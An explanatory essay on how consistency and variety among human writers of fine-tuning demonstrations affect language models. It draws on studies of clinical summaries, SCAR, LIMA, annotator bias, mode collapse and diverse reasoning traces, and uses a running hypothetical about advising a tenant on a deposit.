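A statement can be true and still be a bad training example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) took 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a public set of medical records, and had three small language models draft a summary of each from the notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of the summaries that clinicians had written for the same patients. The researchers fine-tuned each model on its edited drafts. They report similar trends when they trained the models directly on the clinicians' summaries.

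| Model | Match with medical terms in clinicians' summaries (0–1) | Accuracy according to the notes (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

After training, the model's summaries were more like the clinicians' but contained more claims that the notes didn't support. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients and found that the original model's summary was better supported for eight of them.

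Jeong and colleagues suggest this happens because clinicians know things that are not in the model's input, such as what a patient told them or a result that never reached the notes. A clinician who adds a blood result to a summary is reporting a fact, but a model trained to produce such results when they are missing from its input will learn to make them up.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 identify the unsupported edits, then undid them before training. The models kept much of their improvement in matching the clinicians, and their summaries were generally about as well supported as before fine-tuning. The summaries became better supported as the researchers undid more of these edits. This is good evidence for their explanation, although GPT-5.5 agreed with clinicians only 78% of the time about whether the notes supported a sample of edits to Gemma's drafts. Some edits may also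 have seemed unsupported only because MIMIC-III lacks notes that the clinicians had. But the models didn't have those notes either, so the edits were still bad training examples.

No agreement score would reveal this kind of noise, because two doctors who had both seen the blood result would both include it, which would raise their content agreement. The noise also seems to be common. Jeong and colleagues estimate that clinicians made at least one unsupported edit in over 45% of a set of AI-drafted notes from 30,000 real encounters.

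Similarly, if all the writers answering the tenant live in England, they may all give the English rules, although the tenant never mentioned a country. A reviewer in England might approve every answer, and the model would learn to guess where people live. Reviewers should therefore see only the information the model will be given, and ask how the writer could have known that each specific claim applied.

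Expert review like this is slow. In one of the checks by Jeong and colleagues, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, or 18 minutes each. At that rate, reviewing all 480 tenant answers once would take 144 hours, though a short answer about a deposit should take much less time to review than a hospital record.

### Errors that writers share

Writers make *independent errors* when each goes wrong separately. One forgets the deadline, another misreads the question, and a third recommends the wrong court. These mistakes make answers less alike, which lowers agreement. A *shared error* is one that most writers make in the same way, and it raises agreement.

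Checklists seem more likely to produce shared errors, because a mistake in the list reaches everyone who follows it. If the checklist gives the wrong deadline for returning a deposit, all 20 writers will repeat it, including those who would otherwise have looked it up. Open-ended instructions rely more on each writer's knowledge and care, so they should produce more independent errors. No published experiment appears to have tested either claim on written training examples.

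Open-ended instructions don't guarantee independent errors either. Writers may all believe the same myth about tenancy law, and with two minutes and no search engine, they have little chance to discover that it is false. A good checklist could correct the myth for everyone.

The reviewers' verdicts can help find shared errors. If 20% of answers are bad and the errors are independent, the chance that all four answers to a prompt are bad is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Among 60 prompts, the expected number with four bad answers is about 0.1. If the checklist group has five such prompts, the errors are almost certainly not independent.

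That doesn't prove the checklist caused them, because some prompts are harder than others. In the VariErr data, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* found that the odds of disagreeing with the consensus varied more between sentence pairs than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a logarithmic scale). The developer should look at the open-ended answers to the same five prompts. If those are bad too, the likely cause is a difficult prompt or a common misconception. If they are mostly fine, and the reviewers give the same reason for rejecting all the checklist answers, the developer should check the checklist's requirements.

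### Writers who use language models

Writers may also agree because they asked the same chatbot. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people who take part in online research, about 800 of them according to Stanford's business school, and 34% reported using language models to help them answer open-ended questions. That is a share of people, not of answers, and some may have used a model only occasionally. The paper also found that language models' answers were more alike and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed.

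Even a minority of writers using a chatbot could distort the experiment. Suppose 7 of the 20 writers in a group use the same one. Both writers use it in 21 of the 190 possible pairs, or 11%. If those pairs share 80% of their content and all other pairs share 44%, the group's average is 48%. A developer could easily mistake the extra four percentage points for an effect of the instructions.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written with language models, and 14 of the 44 named high similarity between workers' answers as a sign. Six had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently. The true number who received such answers may be higher, because Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that they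 can't yet be detected reliably.

Some contractors on commercial AI projects also use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs for doing so. Much of the work he describes is rating and criticising ChatGPT's responses, so his report doesn't show how common the practice is among people who write demonstrations. Reviewers had internal written instructions not to use AI-detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

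Judging by pattern could be unfair to the checklist group. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers took markup formatting as a sign that a language model had written the text. Honest writers who follow the checklist's layout rules may therefore look more suspicious than honest writers in the open-ended group.

Checklists might also encourage people to use chatbots, because a list of requirements is easy to paste into one. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which retells interviews from *New Scientist*, describes an AI trainer who first used a language model to check her work against the guidelines and later ran everything through one. This is a single anecdote, and the open-ended instructions are even easier to paste because they are only one sentence long.

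The developer should set the same rules for both groups and monitor them the same way. It would also help to have several chatbots answer the 60 prompts under each set of instructions, measure how close each writer's answers are to the chatbots' answers, and recalculate the agreement scores without the closest writers. But some of those writers will be honest people with a conventional style, and removing them will lower agreement whether or not anyone cheated. A better check is to have a few writers from each group answer some prompts under supervision and see whether they agree with each other as much as the unsupervised writers did.

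## When variance between writers harms the model

A developer who knows how much the writers differ, and roughly how many of their answers are wrong, can work out part of the effect on a model trained on those answers from the loss formula. The rest has to come from fine-tuning experiments, most of which compare human-written answers with machine-written ones rather than consistent writers with inconsistent ones.

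### An ideal learner with many writers

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each write a third of the demonstrations, and the developer hands out prompts at random. Let pₖ(y | x) be the probability that writer k gives answer y to prompt x, and let πₖ be that writer's share of the demonstrations. Someone who sees the prompt but doesn't know who will answer it should expect answer y with probability

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ pₖ(y | x)

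The three writers' answers together form a mixture. A model's average loss on these answers equals the unpredictability of the mixture plus a penalty, which is zero only if the model assigns exactly the mixture's probabilities. An ideal learner with unlimited data would therefore answer like each writer a third of the time. It wouldn't blend them, because an answer that none of the three would write is also improbable in the mixture.

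If 10% of the demonstrations are poor, an ideal learner gives poor answers about 10% of the time. In the invented review of the tenant experiment, the corrected noise rate for the checklist group was 22%, so a model that imitated that group perfectly would give a poor answer to more than one user in five.

Text is only slightly harder to predict without knowing who wrote it. When writer k has written an answer, the mixture gives it a probability of at least πₖ times pₖ(y | x), because that product is one of the terms in the sum. With 40 equally frequent writers, the mixture's probability is at least a fortieth of what a model given the writer's identity would assign. The extra loss is therefore at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits per answer. Its average is the *mutual information* between writer and text, the number of bits an answer reveals on average about who wrote it. For a 200-token answer, 5.3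 bits is less than 0.03 bits per token.

That is tiny compared with the rest of the loss. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) measured the *perplexity* of human-written answers under Llama-3-8B. The average for general questions was 4.42, or about 2 bits per token, which means the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

Most of the extra loss also tends to fall near the start of an answer. If Anna always opens with "Yes" and Ben always opens with "First", a model with no information about the writer incurs one extra bit of loss on the first word. That word identifies the writer, so the rest of the answer adds no extra loss.

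A developer can avoid even this harm by including the writer's identity in the training data. Chen and colleagues did so for annotators who chose labels and explained them, either by putting an annotator ID in the prompt or by training a separate adapter (a small set of added weights) for each person. A developer who did the same with demonstrations might be able to request answers like the best writer's.

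The bound doesn't limit how much harm the differences do, because it covers only how much harder the text is to predict. Ben's advice to hold back the last month's rent may be just as predictable as Anna's good advice. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *LIMA* that, with longer training, the perplexity of held-out answers rose while ratings of the model's own answers improved. Ouyang and colleagues had found the same split between loss and quality.

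If having many writers does so little harm by itself, the harm in practice probably comes from poor answers or from training the model on too few examples of each style. An ideal learner with unlimited data would not have the second problem.

### How real models depart from the mixture

Fine-tuned models don't exactly reproduce the proportions in their training data. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) fine-tuned models on people's comments on essays. Questions appeared in 27% of the human comments but in 41.5% of the models'. The models also produced too much praise.

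A model's earlier training may account for some of these departures. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined which images models use in metaphors. Fine-tuning strongly amplified preferences that the models already had, but didn't create new ones under the same conditions. A habit that only a few writers share could therefore become common in the model's output if the model already tended to produce it, while an equally frequent habit might hardly appear.

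Developers can also change the proportions when the model generates text by setting its *temperature*. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose 90% of writers give the tenant the correct 14-day deadline and 10% give a 30-day deadline. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong deadline falls from 10% to about 1%.

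*Transcendence* (2024) analyzes this effect theoretically. A model that reproduces the distribution of its experts' choices can't outperform the best of them. Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote, so the model can outperform every expert if the most popular choices are better than any one expert's choices.

Sampling at a low temperature favors the most common answer, which harms the user when most writers make the same mistake. If 60% of writers give the same wrong deadline, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability that the model gives it to 69%. This is a reason to worry more about shared errors, which a faulty checklist can create, than about the same number of independent ones.

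Harmless differences between good answers can also make a bad answer more likely. Suppose 80% of writers give good advice but begin in eight different ways, each with a share of 10%, while the other 20% all begin with "Withhold" and go on to give Ben's advice. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% raises the bad opening from 20% to 33%, because the bad answers begin alike and the good ones don't. Having the writers of good answers agree on how to begin would fix this, even if the rest of their answers differed.

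### Learning from the worst writers

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, states that "even with proficient annotators, each individual writes with significant variation". According to the report, a model fine-tuned on their answers learns this variation, including "the tail-end of poorly executed annotation", and the writing ability of the most skilled annotators caps the model's performance.

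These remarks fit the mixture formula, and *Transcendence* derives the same cap for a model that reproduces its experts' distribution directly. But the remarks come from a discussion of lessons learned, not from an experiment that varied the number of writers or how consistently they wrote. Meta's developers also noticed that data from different vendors could lead to "markedly different" model performance. They gave no figures, and vendors can differ in their prompts and quality checks as well as their writers.

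"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" suggests that people are probably more consistent at choosing between two answers than at writing one. It reports that training on these choices quickly taught the reward model to give poor answers low scores, and that the worst answers gradually disappeared from the chat model's output. A developer who plans to train on such choices may therefore be able to tolerate more poor demonstrations than one who stops after supervised fine-tuning.

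Without that stage, the damage may be larger than the mixture predicts. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that when 10% of the training data was incorrect, technical performance and safety both fell sharply compared with GPT-4o before fine-tuning. An ideal learner that started from near-perfect results should have lost only about ten points. However, some of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself, since the comparison is with the original model, and the study recommends avoiding unnecessary fine-tuning. The result is a good reason to take a 10% noise rate seriously, but other datasets may not show the same drop, because the mistakes in demonstrations are usually more mixed, and many are omissions rather than false statements.

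### Few examples of each style

Each writer in the tenant experiment contributes only 12 of a group's 240 answers. InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors would have written about 325 demonstrations each if they had shared the 13,000 prompts equally. If every writer handles complaints, requests for code and questions about law differently, the model may see only a few examples of how each writer handles each kind of request.

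Robotics researchers have a similar problem. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) notes that when several people operate a robot to show it a task, they use many strategies, some of which "lack sufficient examples for effective learning". Others are hard for the robot to copy, such as picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. The analogy is loose, because a language model has already been trained on a lot of text in most ordinary styles.

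*LIMA* is the best-known attempt to avoid the problem by making answers uniform. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They chose varied prompts but wanted answers that were "stylistically aligned with each other". They took 750 examples from websites, wrote 200 themselves and drew the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks, slightly editing some to match their own style. Automatic filters removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short, very long or in the first person. When writing their own answers, they aimed for a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

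Crowd workers rated the resulting model's answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, for 43% of test prompts. This shows that a small, carefully chosen dataset can work well. It doesn't show that the uniform style was responsible, because Zhou and colleagues didn't train a matching model on 1,000 equally good answers in varied styles. They say that preliminary experiments favoured their consistent format, but they give no figures. They suspect the format helped the model reason through the question, which would be an advantage of that particular format, not of consistency in general.

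One of their follow-up tests comes closer to measuring the effect of style. They trained one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's answers half a point higher on a six-point scale. But the filters selected for high ratings as well as a suitable style, so we can't attribute the difference to style alone.

Other results in *LIMA* suggest that a model can learn a format from very few examples. Adding 30 conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%, and as few as six examples could determine whether the model learned to produce text with a complex structure. A dozen answers by one writer may therefore be enough to teach the model a format, but also that writer's bad habit, particularly if nobody else answered that kind of prompt.

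### The same answers in three versions

The *SCAR* experiments, first published in 2024 and revised in 2025, tested the effect of consistency more directly. Li and colleagues began with programming questions from Stack Exchange and general questions from the *LIMA* dataset, and prepared three kinds of answer:

- the original answers by many different people
- "referenced" answers, in which a chat model rewrote the human answer but kept its meaning
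- "direct" answers, which the chat model wrote without seeing the human one

They measured two aspects of style. *Linguistic form* covers features such as function words, sentence length, punctuation and layout. One measure of it is the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which they applied to function words such as "the" and "because". *Instructional surprisal* is how unexpected an answer is for its prompt, measured by perplexity. For both, a smaller standard deviation across the dataset means greater consistency.

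Rewriting should change an answer's form but not how surprising its content is, so Li and colleagues dropped prompts where rewriting changed the perplexity too much. This left 944 programming questions and 407 general ones. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on the programming answers and Llama-3-8B on the general ones. For programming, they report pass@1, the percentage of test problems a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over four programming languages. For general questions, they report how often a judge preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, after correcting for length.

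These are the results when GPT-3.5 was the chat model:

| | Human | Rewritten | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: spread of type-token ratio | 24.23 | 8.16 | 8.14 |
| Programming: spread of perplexity | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Programming: pass@1 | 26.56 | 29.82 | 31.00 |
| General: spread of type-token ratio | 20.49 | 18.43 | 16.06 |
| General: spread of perplexity | 1.53 | 1.52 | 0.64 |
| General: win rate (%) | 1.93 | 3.64 | 5.67 |

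GPT-4 rated samples of the three versions as similar in helpfulness and correctness. Li and colleagues conclude that, among answers of similar quality, more consistent ones train better models. Their best evidence is the rewritten programming answers, which became far more uniform in form while the spread of perplexity stayed the same and pass@1 rose by 3.3 points.

This tests how training text affects the model, not whether a checklist would produce the same uniformity in people's writing. Even the *LIMA* answers, which Zhou and colleagues had curated for style, were less consistent than the machine-written ones on most measures.

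The gain from rewriting also varied with the amount of data. With all 10,000 programming questions, models trained on human answers had a pass@1 score of 31.65, and those trained on rewritten answers scored 31.66, although the rewritten answers were again much more uniform. When each model had ten attempts per problem, the one trained on rewritten answers still led by about two points. A larger dataset may give a model enough examples of each style that a consistent style matters less. But the larger set also included the prompts that Li and colleagues had filtered out of the smaller one, so size isn't the only difference.

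In the same 10,000-question comparison, direct answers raised pass@1 to 35.11. They were barely more consistent than the rewritten answers on either measure, and GPT-4 rated their quality slightly lower, so something else about them must have helped.

### What else the chat model changed

Rewriting changes the average style of the answers as well as how much the style varies. In the smaller programming set, the average sentence was 124 words long in the human answers and 46 in the rewritten ones. The model may have learned more from the rewritten answers because they were clearer rather than because their style was more consistent. Machine-written answers may also spell out more steps. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) tried to separate this possible effect from that of the model's familiarity with the text.

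Familiarity is a serious rival explanation, because the more consistent answers were also closer to what the model already found likely. These are the figures for all seven versions of the general answers in *SCAR*, with perplexity measured by the same model that Li and colleagues then fine-tuned:

| Answers | Average perplexity | Spread of perplexity | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.42 | 1.53 | 1.93 |
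| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.64 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 70B | 3.51 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| Rewritten by Llama 2 13B | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.77 |
| Direct, GPT-3.5 | 2.51 | 0.64 | 5.67 |
| Direct, Llama 2 70B | 2.09 | 0.42 | 6.25 |
| Direct, Llama 2 13B | 2.06 | 0.38 | 6.22 |

The versions rank in the same order by average perplexity as by spread, so the win rates can't show whether the model benefited from consistent answers or from familiar ones.

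Familiarity doesn't fully explain the results in *SCAR*, though. In the smaller programming set, rewriting hardly changed average perplexity (from 1.85 to 1.84), yet pass@1 improved. Models trained on data selected only for lowest perplexity also did worse than those trained on data selected for consistent style and quality.

Another problem with the general results is that the judge, Llama-3-70B, may have favored answers in the style of a chat model, whatever their content. It could still have this bias even though it agreed with people's preferences about as often as people agreed with each other. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that scores for machine-written and human summaries differed much less when models rated each summary separately than when they had to choose between two. This suggests that small differences in writing affect the result more in a forced choice, which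 is the method behind the *SCAR* win rates.

The last row of the table is a reason for caution. GPT-4 rated the Llama 2 13B answers clearly below the human ones (3.29 against 3.86 for helpfulness, and 3.48 against 4.14 for correctness), yet the model trained on the Llama answers had more than three times the win rate of the model trained on the human ones. Either the style of the Llama answers made up for their lower quality, or the judge rewarded style.

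On programming tests, which don't depend on a judge's taste, consistency didn't compensate for bad code. The direct programming answers by Llama 2 13B were very consistent in form but scored only 1.85 for helpfulness and 1.70 for correctness, compared with 3.29 and 3.70 for people's answers. With the smaller training set, pass@1 was 26.42, about the same as with human answers. With 10,000 questions, it fell to 25.13, 6.5 points below the human version.

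### Attempts to separate the causes

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on various datasets and found that perplexity consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked. This supports familiarity as a cause, but a correlation across datasets can't rule out consistency or machine authorship. These possible causes are hard to separate. For example, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that machine-written passages consistently had lower perplexity than human-written ones in the search datasets it examined.

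*Shape of Thought* (2025) partly separates the effect of wording from the effect of correctness. Researchers trained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on step-by-step solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Machine-written solutions often produced better models than correct human-written ones, even when every machine-written solution ended in a wrong answer. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble the model's own output also improved results. The human solutions were already correct, so their wording must have been part of the problem.

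That result supports familiarity as the explanation, but paraphrasing with a model probably also makes the solutions more alike. Errors still do harm, and performance fell steadily as the researchers introduced more of them. Many of the solutions with wrong answers contained useful steps, but a tenant who gets four sensible steps and a wrong deadline may still lose the deposit.

Comparing chat models with each other as teachers avoids mixing human and machine writers. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), each student model trained on one teacher's answers to the same set of prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a benchmark, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student, so having a single author is evidently not enough to make training data good. Students also picked up their teachers' style of reasoning, including roughly how long they reasoned. *How to Fine-Tune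 a Reasoning Model?* (2026) treats a mismatch in style between teacher and student as a separate problem, and proposes a method in which the student writes the stylistic parts of each training answer and the teacher writes the parts that carry the skill.

*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) used two telecommunications benchmarks to compare a model trained on solutions from one machine teacher with a model trained on solutions from several. After supervised fine-tuning, the single-teacher model scored higher on both, by 72.0 to 68.0 and 59.0 to 42.0. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. After this stage, the multi-teacher model scored higher on both, by 75.0 to 65.2 and 75.0 to 72.9. The researchers credit the diversity of teachers, but the datasets also differed in how the teachers generated their solutions.

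*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) kept the number of training solutions equal and varied the number of machine teachers from one to five. After reinforcement learning, models with several teachers did better than those with one in all 32 comparisons with one attempt per problem, and in 30 of 32 with 64 attempts. Each condition had only one training run, and on one benchmark, Minerva, the advantage reversed for three and four teachers once the models had several attempts. The solutions were machine-written and covered reasoning problems, so the results can't show how much 20 human writers should vary when they advise a tenant. But the results make it risky to assume that the most uniform dataset will also be best after further training.

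## When variety between writers helps the model

Uniform writing can leave a dataset narrower than the task the model has to learn. Even instructions that list no requirements can cause this, because writers copy the examples they see. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets that crowd workers wrote to test language understanding. Most of the workers wrote questions, and their instructions included up to 19 examples.

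For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common wording pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, about 73% of those examples followed the pattern, as did about 60% of what the workers wrote. In one set of instructions, for questions about the duration of events, all three examples used "how long". The phrase also appeared in 88% of the questions in the test set, though "what is the duration of" would also have worked.

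Some of this uniformity could come from the task itself. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples:

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Event duration: share with the dominant pattern | 68% | 38% |
| Event duration: number of different patterns | 4 | 10 |
| Who or what a text refers to: share with the dominant pattern | 32% | 8% |
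| Who or what a text refers to: number of different patterns | 5 | 9 |

Ten students is a small sample, but the differences are large. The task accounts for part of the pattern, since 38% of the duration questions followed that pattern even without examples.

Adding examples doesn't necessarily help. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' writing than in the examples, even though these datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool. For the tenant prompt, some writers might then see a numbered list and others a single paragraph.

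### Training on one kind of question

Parmar and colleagues also fine-tuned models on seven of the datasets. They trained some models only on questions with the dominant pattern and others on all the questions. These are the average scores on test questions with and without the pattern, mostly for two sizes of a model called T5:

| Training questions | Model size | With pattern | Without pattern | Drop |
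|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant pattern only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Dominant pattern only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| All | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| All | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

The largest gap was on DROP, a dataset that tests numerical reasoning about passages. A model trained only on DROP's "how many" questions scored 75.7 on more questions of that kind and 31.8 on the rest. Training on all the questions raised these scores to 76.0 and 78.9. The full training set was also 60% larger, but more data alone would presumably have raised the "how many" score by more than 0.3 points.

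The averages exaggerate how much more robust the large models were, because only the base models' averages include DROP. On the other six datasets, the base models' performance fell by about 16%, which is twice the large models' decline rather than three times. The performance of the large version of another model, BART, still fell by 22% after training on the dominant pattern alone.

All these models are old and small by current standards, and the largest T5 among them has 770 million parameters. A current model will have been trained on most ways of asking a question before fine-tuning, so it may lose much less.

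Demonstrations also differ from these datasets in that the workers wrote questions, which the models received as input, while writers of demonstrations write answers. The training results are therefore evidence that varied prompts help, but not that varied writers do. The workers' copying of examples seems more likely to carry over to demonstrations, because a writer who sees three numbered lists has the same reason to write a fourth.

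A test can easily miss such a weakness. The dominant patterns were about as common in the test questions as in the training questions, so an overall score mostly measured performance on familiar wording. The same would happen if a developer took training and test prompts from the same writers.

### Does a varied dataset keep the model varied?

A fine-tuned model usually gives more similar answers to a repeated question than the pretrained model it came from. Varied demonstrations should prevent this if the cause is narrow training data, but they may not be enough if it is the training method.

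Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the data the same and changed the method. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions and answers, and measured how many words and phrases a model's answers to one prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100. On short instructions, the overlap rose after fine-tuning for all six models, from 12.7 to 44.5 for a Mistral model. On story prompts, it roughly doubled for five models and fell slightly for Qwen-3, which had already been through other training.

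Fine-tuning also made the answers better. A language model rated the Mistral answers to short instructions 3.8 out of 5 before and 4.2 after, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing.

With a different loss, which Klypa and Cherednichenko call TOFU, the same data produced an overlap of 21.2 and a rating of 4.0. TOFU changes the standard loss in two ways. It scales the update for each token according to the probability p that the model already gives it:

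g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 2, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of about 0.03, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of about 1.2. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model still gives a low probability, including those that reflect habits only a few writers share.

TOFU also sharpens the model's probabilities before comparing them with the data, as a low temperature does, so the unsharpened probabilities can stay more spread out. Suppose 90% of writers begin with "Yes" and 10% with "First", and the sharpening squares the probabilities. Leaving aside the weights, the loss is then lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 75% and "First" 25%, because 0.75² is nine times 0.25². Real training stops before reaching that point. If the 10% were instead giving the tenant a wrong deadline, the loss would likewise be lowest when the model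 gave that mistake a probability of 25%, so training with this kind of loss requires cleaner demonstrations than training with the standard loss.

The variety in the training data also matters. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, fine-tuned a model with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 short stories. One set had 5 topics in equal shares, another had 14 and a third had 48. After standard fine-tuning, the variety of topics in the model's own stories followed the variety in its training set. Sets with 8, 12 or 23 personas gave the same result.

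Other experiments measured variety as the entropy of labels that a language model gave each story for its location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes. Entropy is higher when the stories are spread over more values. It was lower when a model was fine-tuned for longer, fit its fine-tuning data more closely, or had a larger fine-tuning set. Among published Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones.

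Springer and colleagues propose *annotation-anchored training*, which separates the choice of what to write about from learning how to write it:

1. During pretraining, short tags precede each passage and describe its topic, setting, people and so on.
2. During fine-tuning, each answer has tags too, but they don't count toward the loss, so training doesn't directly teach the model to prefer the tags in the fine-tuning data.
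3. When answering, the model first generates tags and then writes an answer to match them.

For the model with 2.5 billion parameters, entropy was 8.56 before fine-tuning, 6.88 after standard fine-tuning and 8.30 with the tags. Average accuracy on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests was almost the same with both methods. The tags helped less when they were added only during fine-tuning. In a smaller model, this gave an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method, which uses the tags from the start, and 6.64 for standard fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model would therefore get less from this method.

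Both the training data and the training method affect how varied a model's output is. Varied demonstrations preserve some variety under standard training, but 20 writers can't match the range of the text in pretraining, and training on the same answers with a different loss preserves more. Neither study compared groups of human writers, and both measured how varied the output was, not whether users benefited.

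### Approaches, users and wordings

Answers to the tenant can differ in approach (sending a formal letter or going to small-claims court), in wording, or in how they fit the user, and these differences are mostly unrelated.

A model can only guess at what a prompt doesn't reveal, so it needs variety across prompts to learn to fit its answers to the user. A checklist can remove that variety, as in the earlier example with invented length figures. Experiments on mathematics and puzzles can't test how much this matters, because every user wants the same solution to a given problem.

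There is little evidence that varied wording helps the model. The SCAR experiments found that a more consistent style often helped. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* compared models trained on solutions chosen for differences in their steps with models trained on solutions chosen for differences in their words. After further training, the models trained on solutions with varied steps did better on average. The measure of steps can also pick up some differences in wording, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the two.

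That leaves different approaches, and nearly all the evidence for those comes from reasoning problems with answers that a program can check.

### Varied approaches before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only favour a successful attempt if the model sometimes makes one. A common version compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group of attempts, so if they all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to favour. With G attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

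1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 8% when p is 0.01 and 57% when p is 0.1. A model trained on several approaches may occasionally solve a problem that a model trained on only one would not, and reinforcement learning can build on that success.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* compares two sets of correct solutions from the same pool, one with varied sequences of steps and the other with similar ones. Two copies of the same model were fine-tuned on equal numbers of solutions, one copy on each set, and then given the same reinforcement learning. On kinds of puzzle that were absent from the fine-tuning data, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the puzzles within eight attempts. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed,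 and missed 53 that the other solved. These numbers come from single training runs.

Their evidence for the explanation is more limited. Before reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on varied solutions had mixed results on 35 of 64 mathematics problems (54.7%), compared with 30 (46.9%) for a model fine-tuned on similar solutions.

A single writer can also produce varied approaches. When one model wrote all the candidate solutions, choosing varied ones still raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 3.4 to 6.2 points, averaged over ten mathematics benchmarks. But many answers can share one approach, as when twenty people all recommend a letter to the landlord in different words. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, examined 1,600 mathematics problems from an existing dataset, each with at least ten solutions. For 58% of the problems, a language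 model judged that every solution used essentially the same strategy.

*Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) also reports that models with more varied reasoning after supervised fine-tuning tended to be more accurate after reinforcement learning, which their accuracy before it did not predict. A developer who judges demonstrations only by the model's score right after fine-tuning could therefore choose the wrong set. Changing the training method can also help. With *PriFT* (2026), which uses the pretrained model's knowledge to guide fine-tuning, one model's average score after reinforcement learning was 5 points above the best alternative. The researchers associate this with more varied output. *SED-SFT* (2026) also reports better reinforcement learning results after changing the loss to encourage variety.

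Reinforcement learning may remove the variety a model starts with. In *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026), the reasoning of two models that handle images and text became much less varied within the first 20 steps of reinforcement learning. This weakens the case for varied demonstrations if the product is meant to offer users different answers, but it matters less if the aim is to find a good approach and keep it. Some variety can survive. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces*, correct answers from the models with varied fine-tuning data still differed about 15% more in their wording after reinforcement learning.

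All of this assumes that a program can recognise success. No program can check whether advice got someone's deposit back, so a developer would have to rely on people's ratings or on a model trained to predict them. Varied approaches would help only if those ratings favoured the better advice. Variety still gives some protection against shared errors, because a model that has seen only one piece of bad advice has no better advice to draw on.

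### More answers or more prompts?

The strongest argument against seeking variety between writers is that the money for a second writer's answer could instead pay for an answer to a new prompt. The DROP result supports this argument, since the model's weakness disappeared when its training questions covered more of the task. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also reports that adding 16,000 new mathematics prompts, with one answer each, improved results on a 2024 competition by 4%. Performance rose further with later versions of the dataset, which had both more prompts and more answers per prompt.

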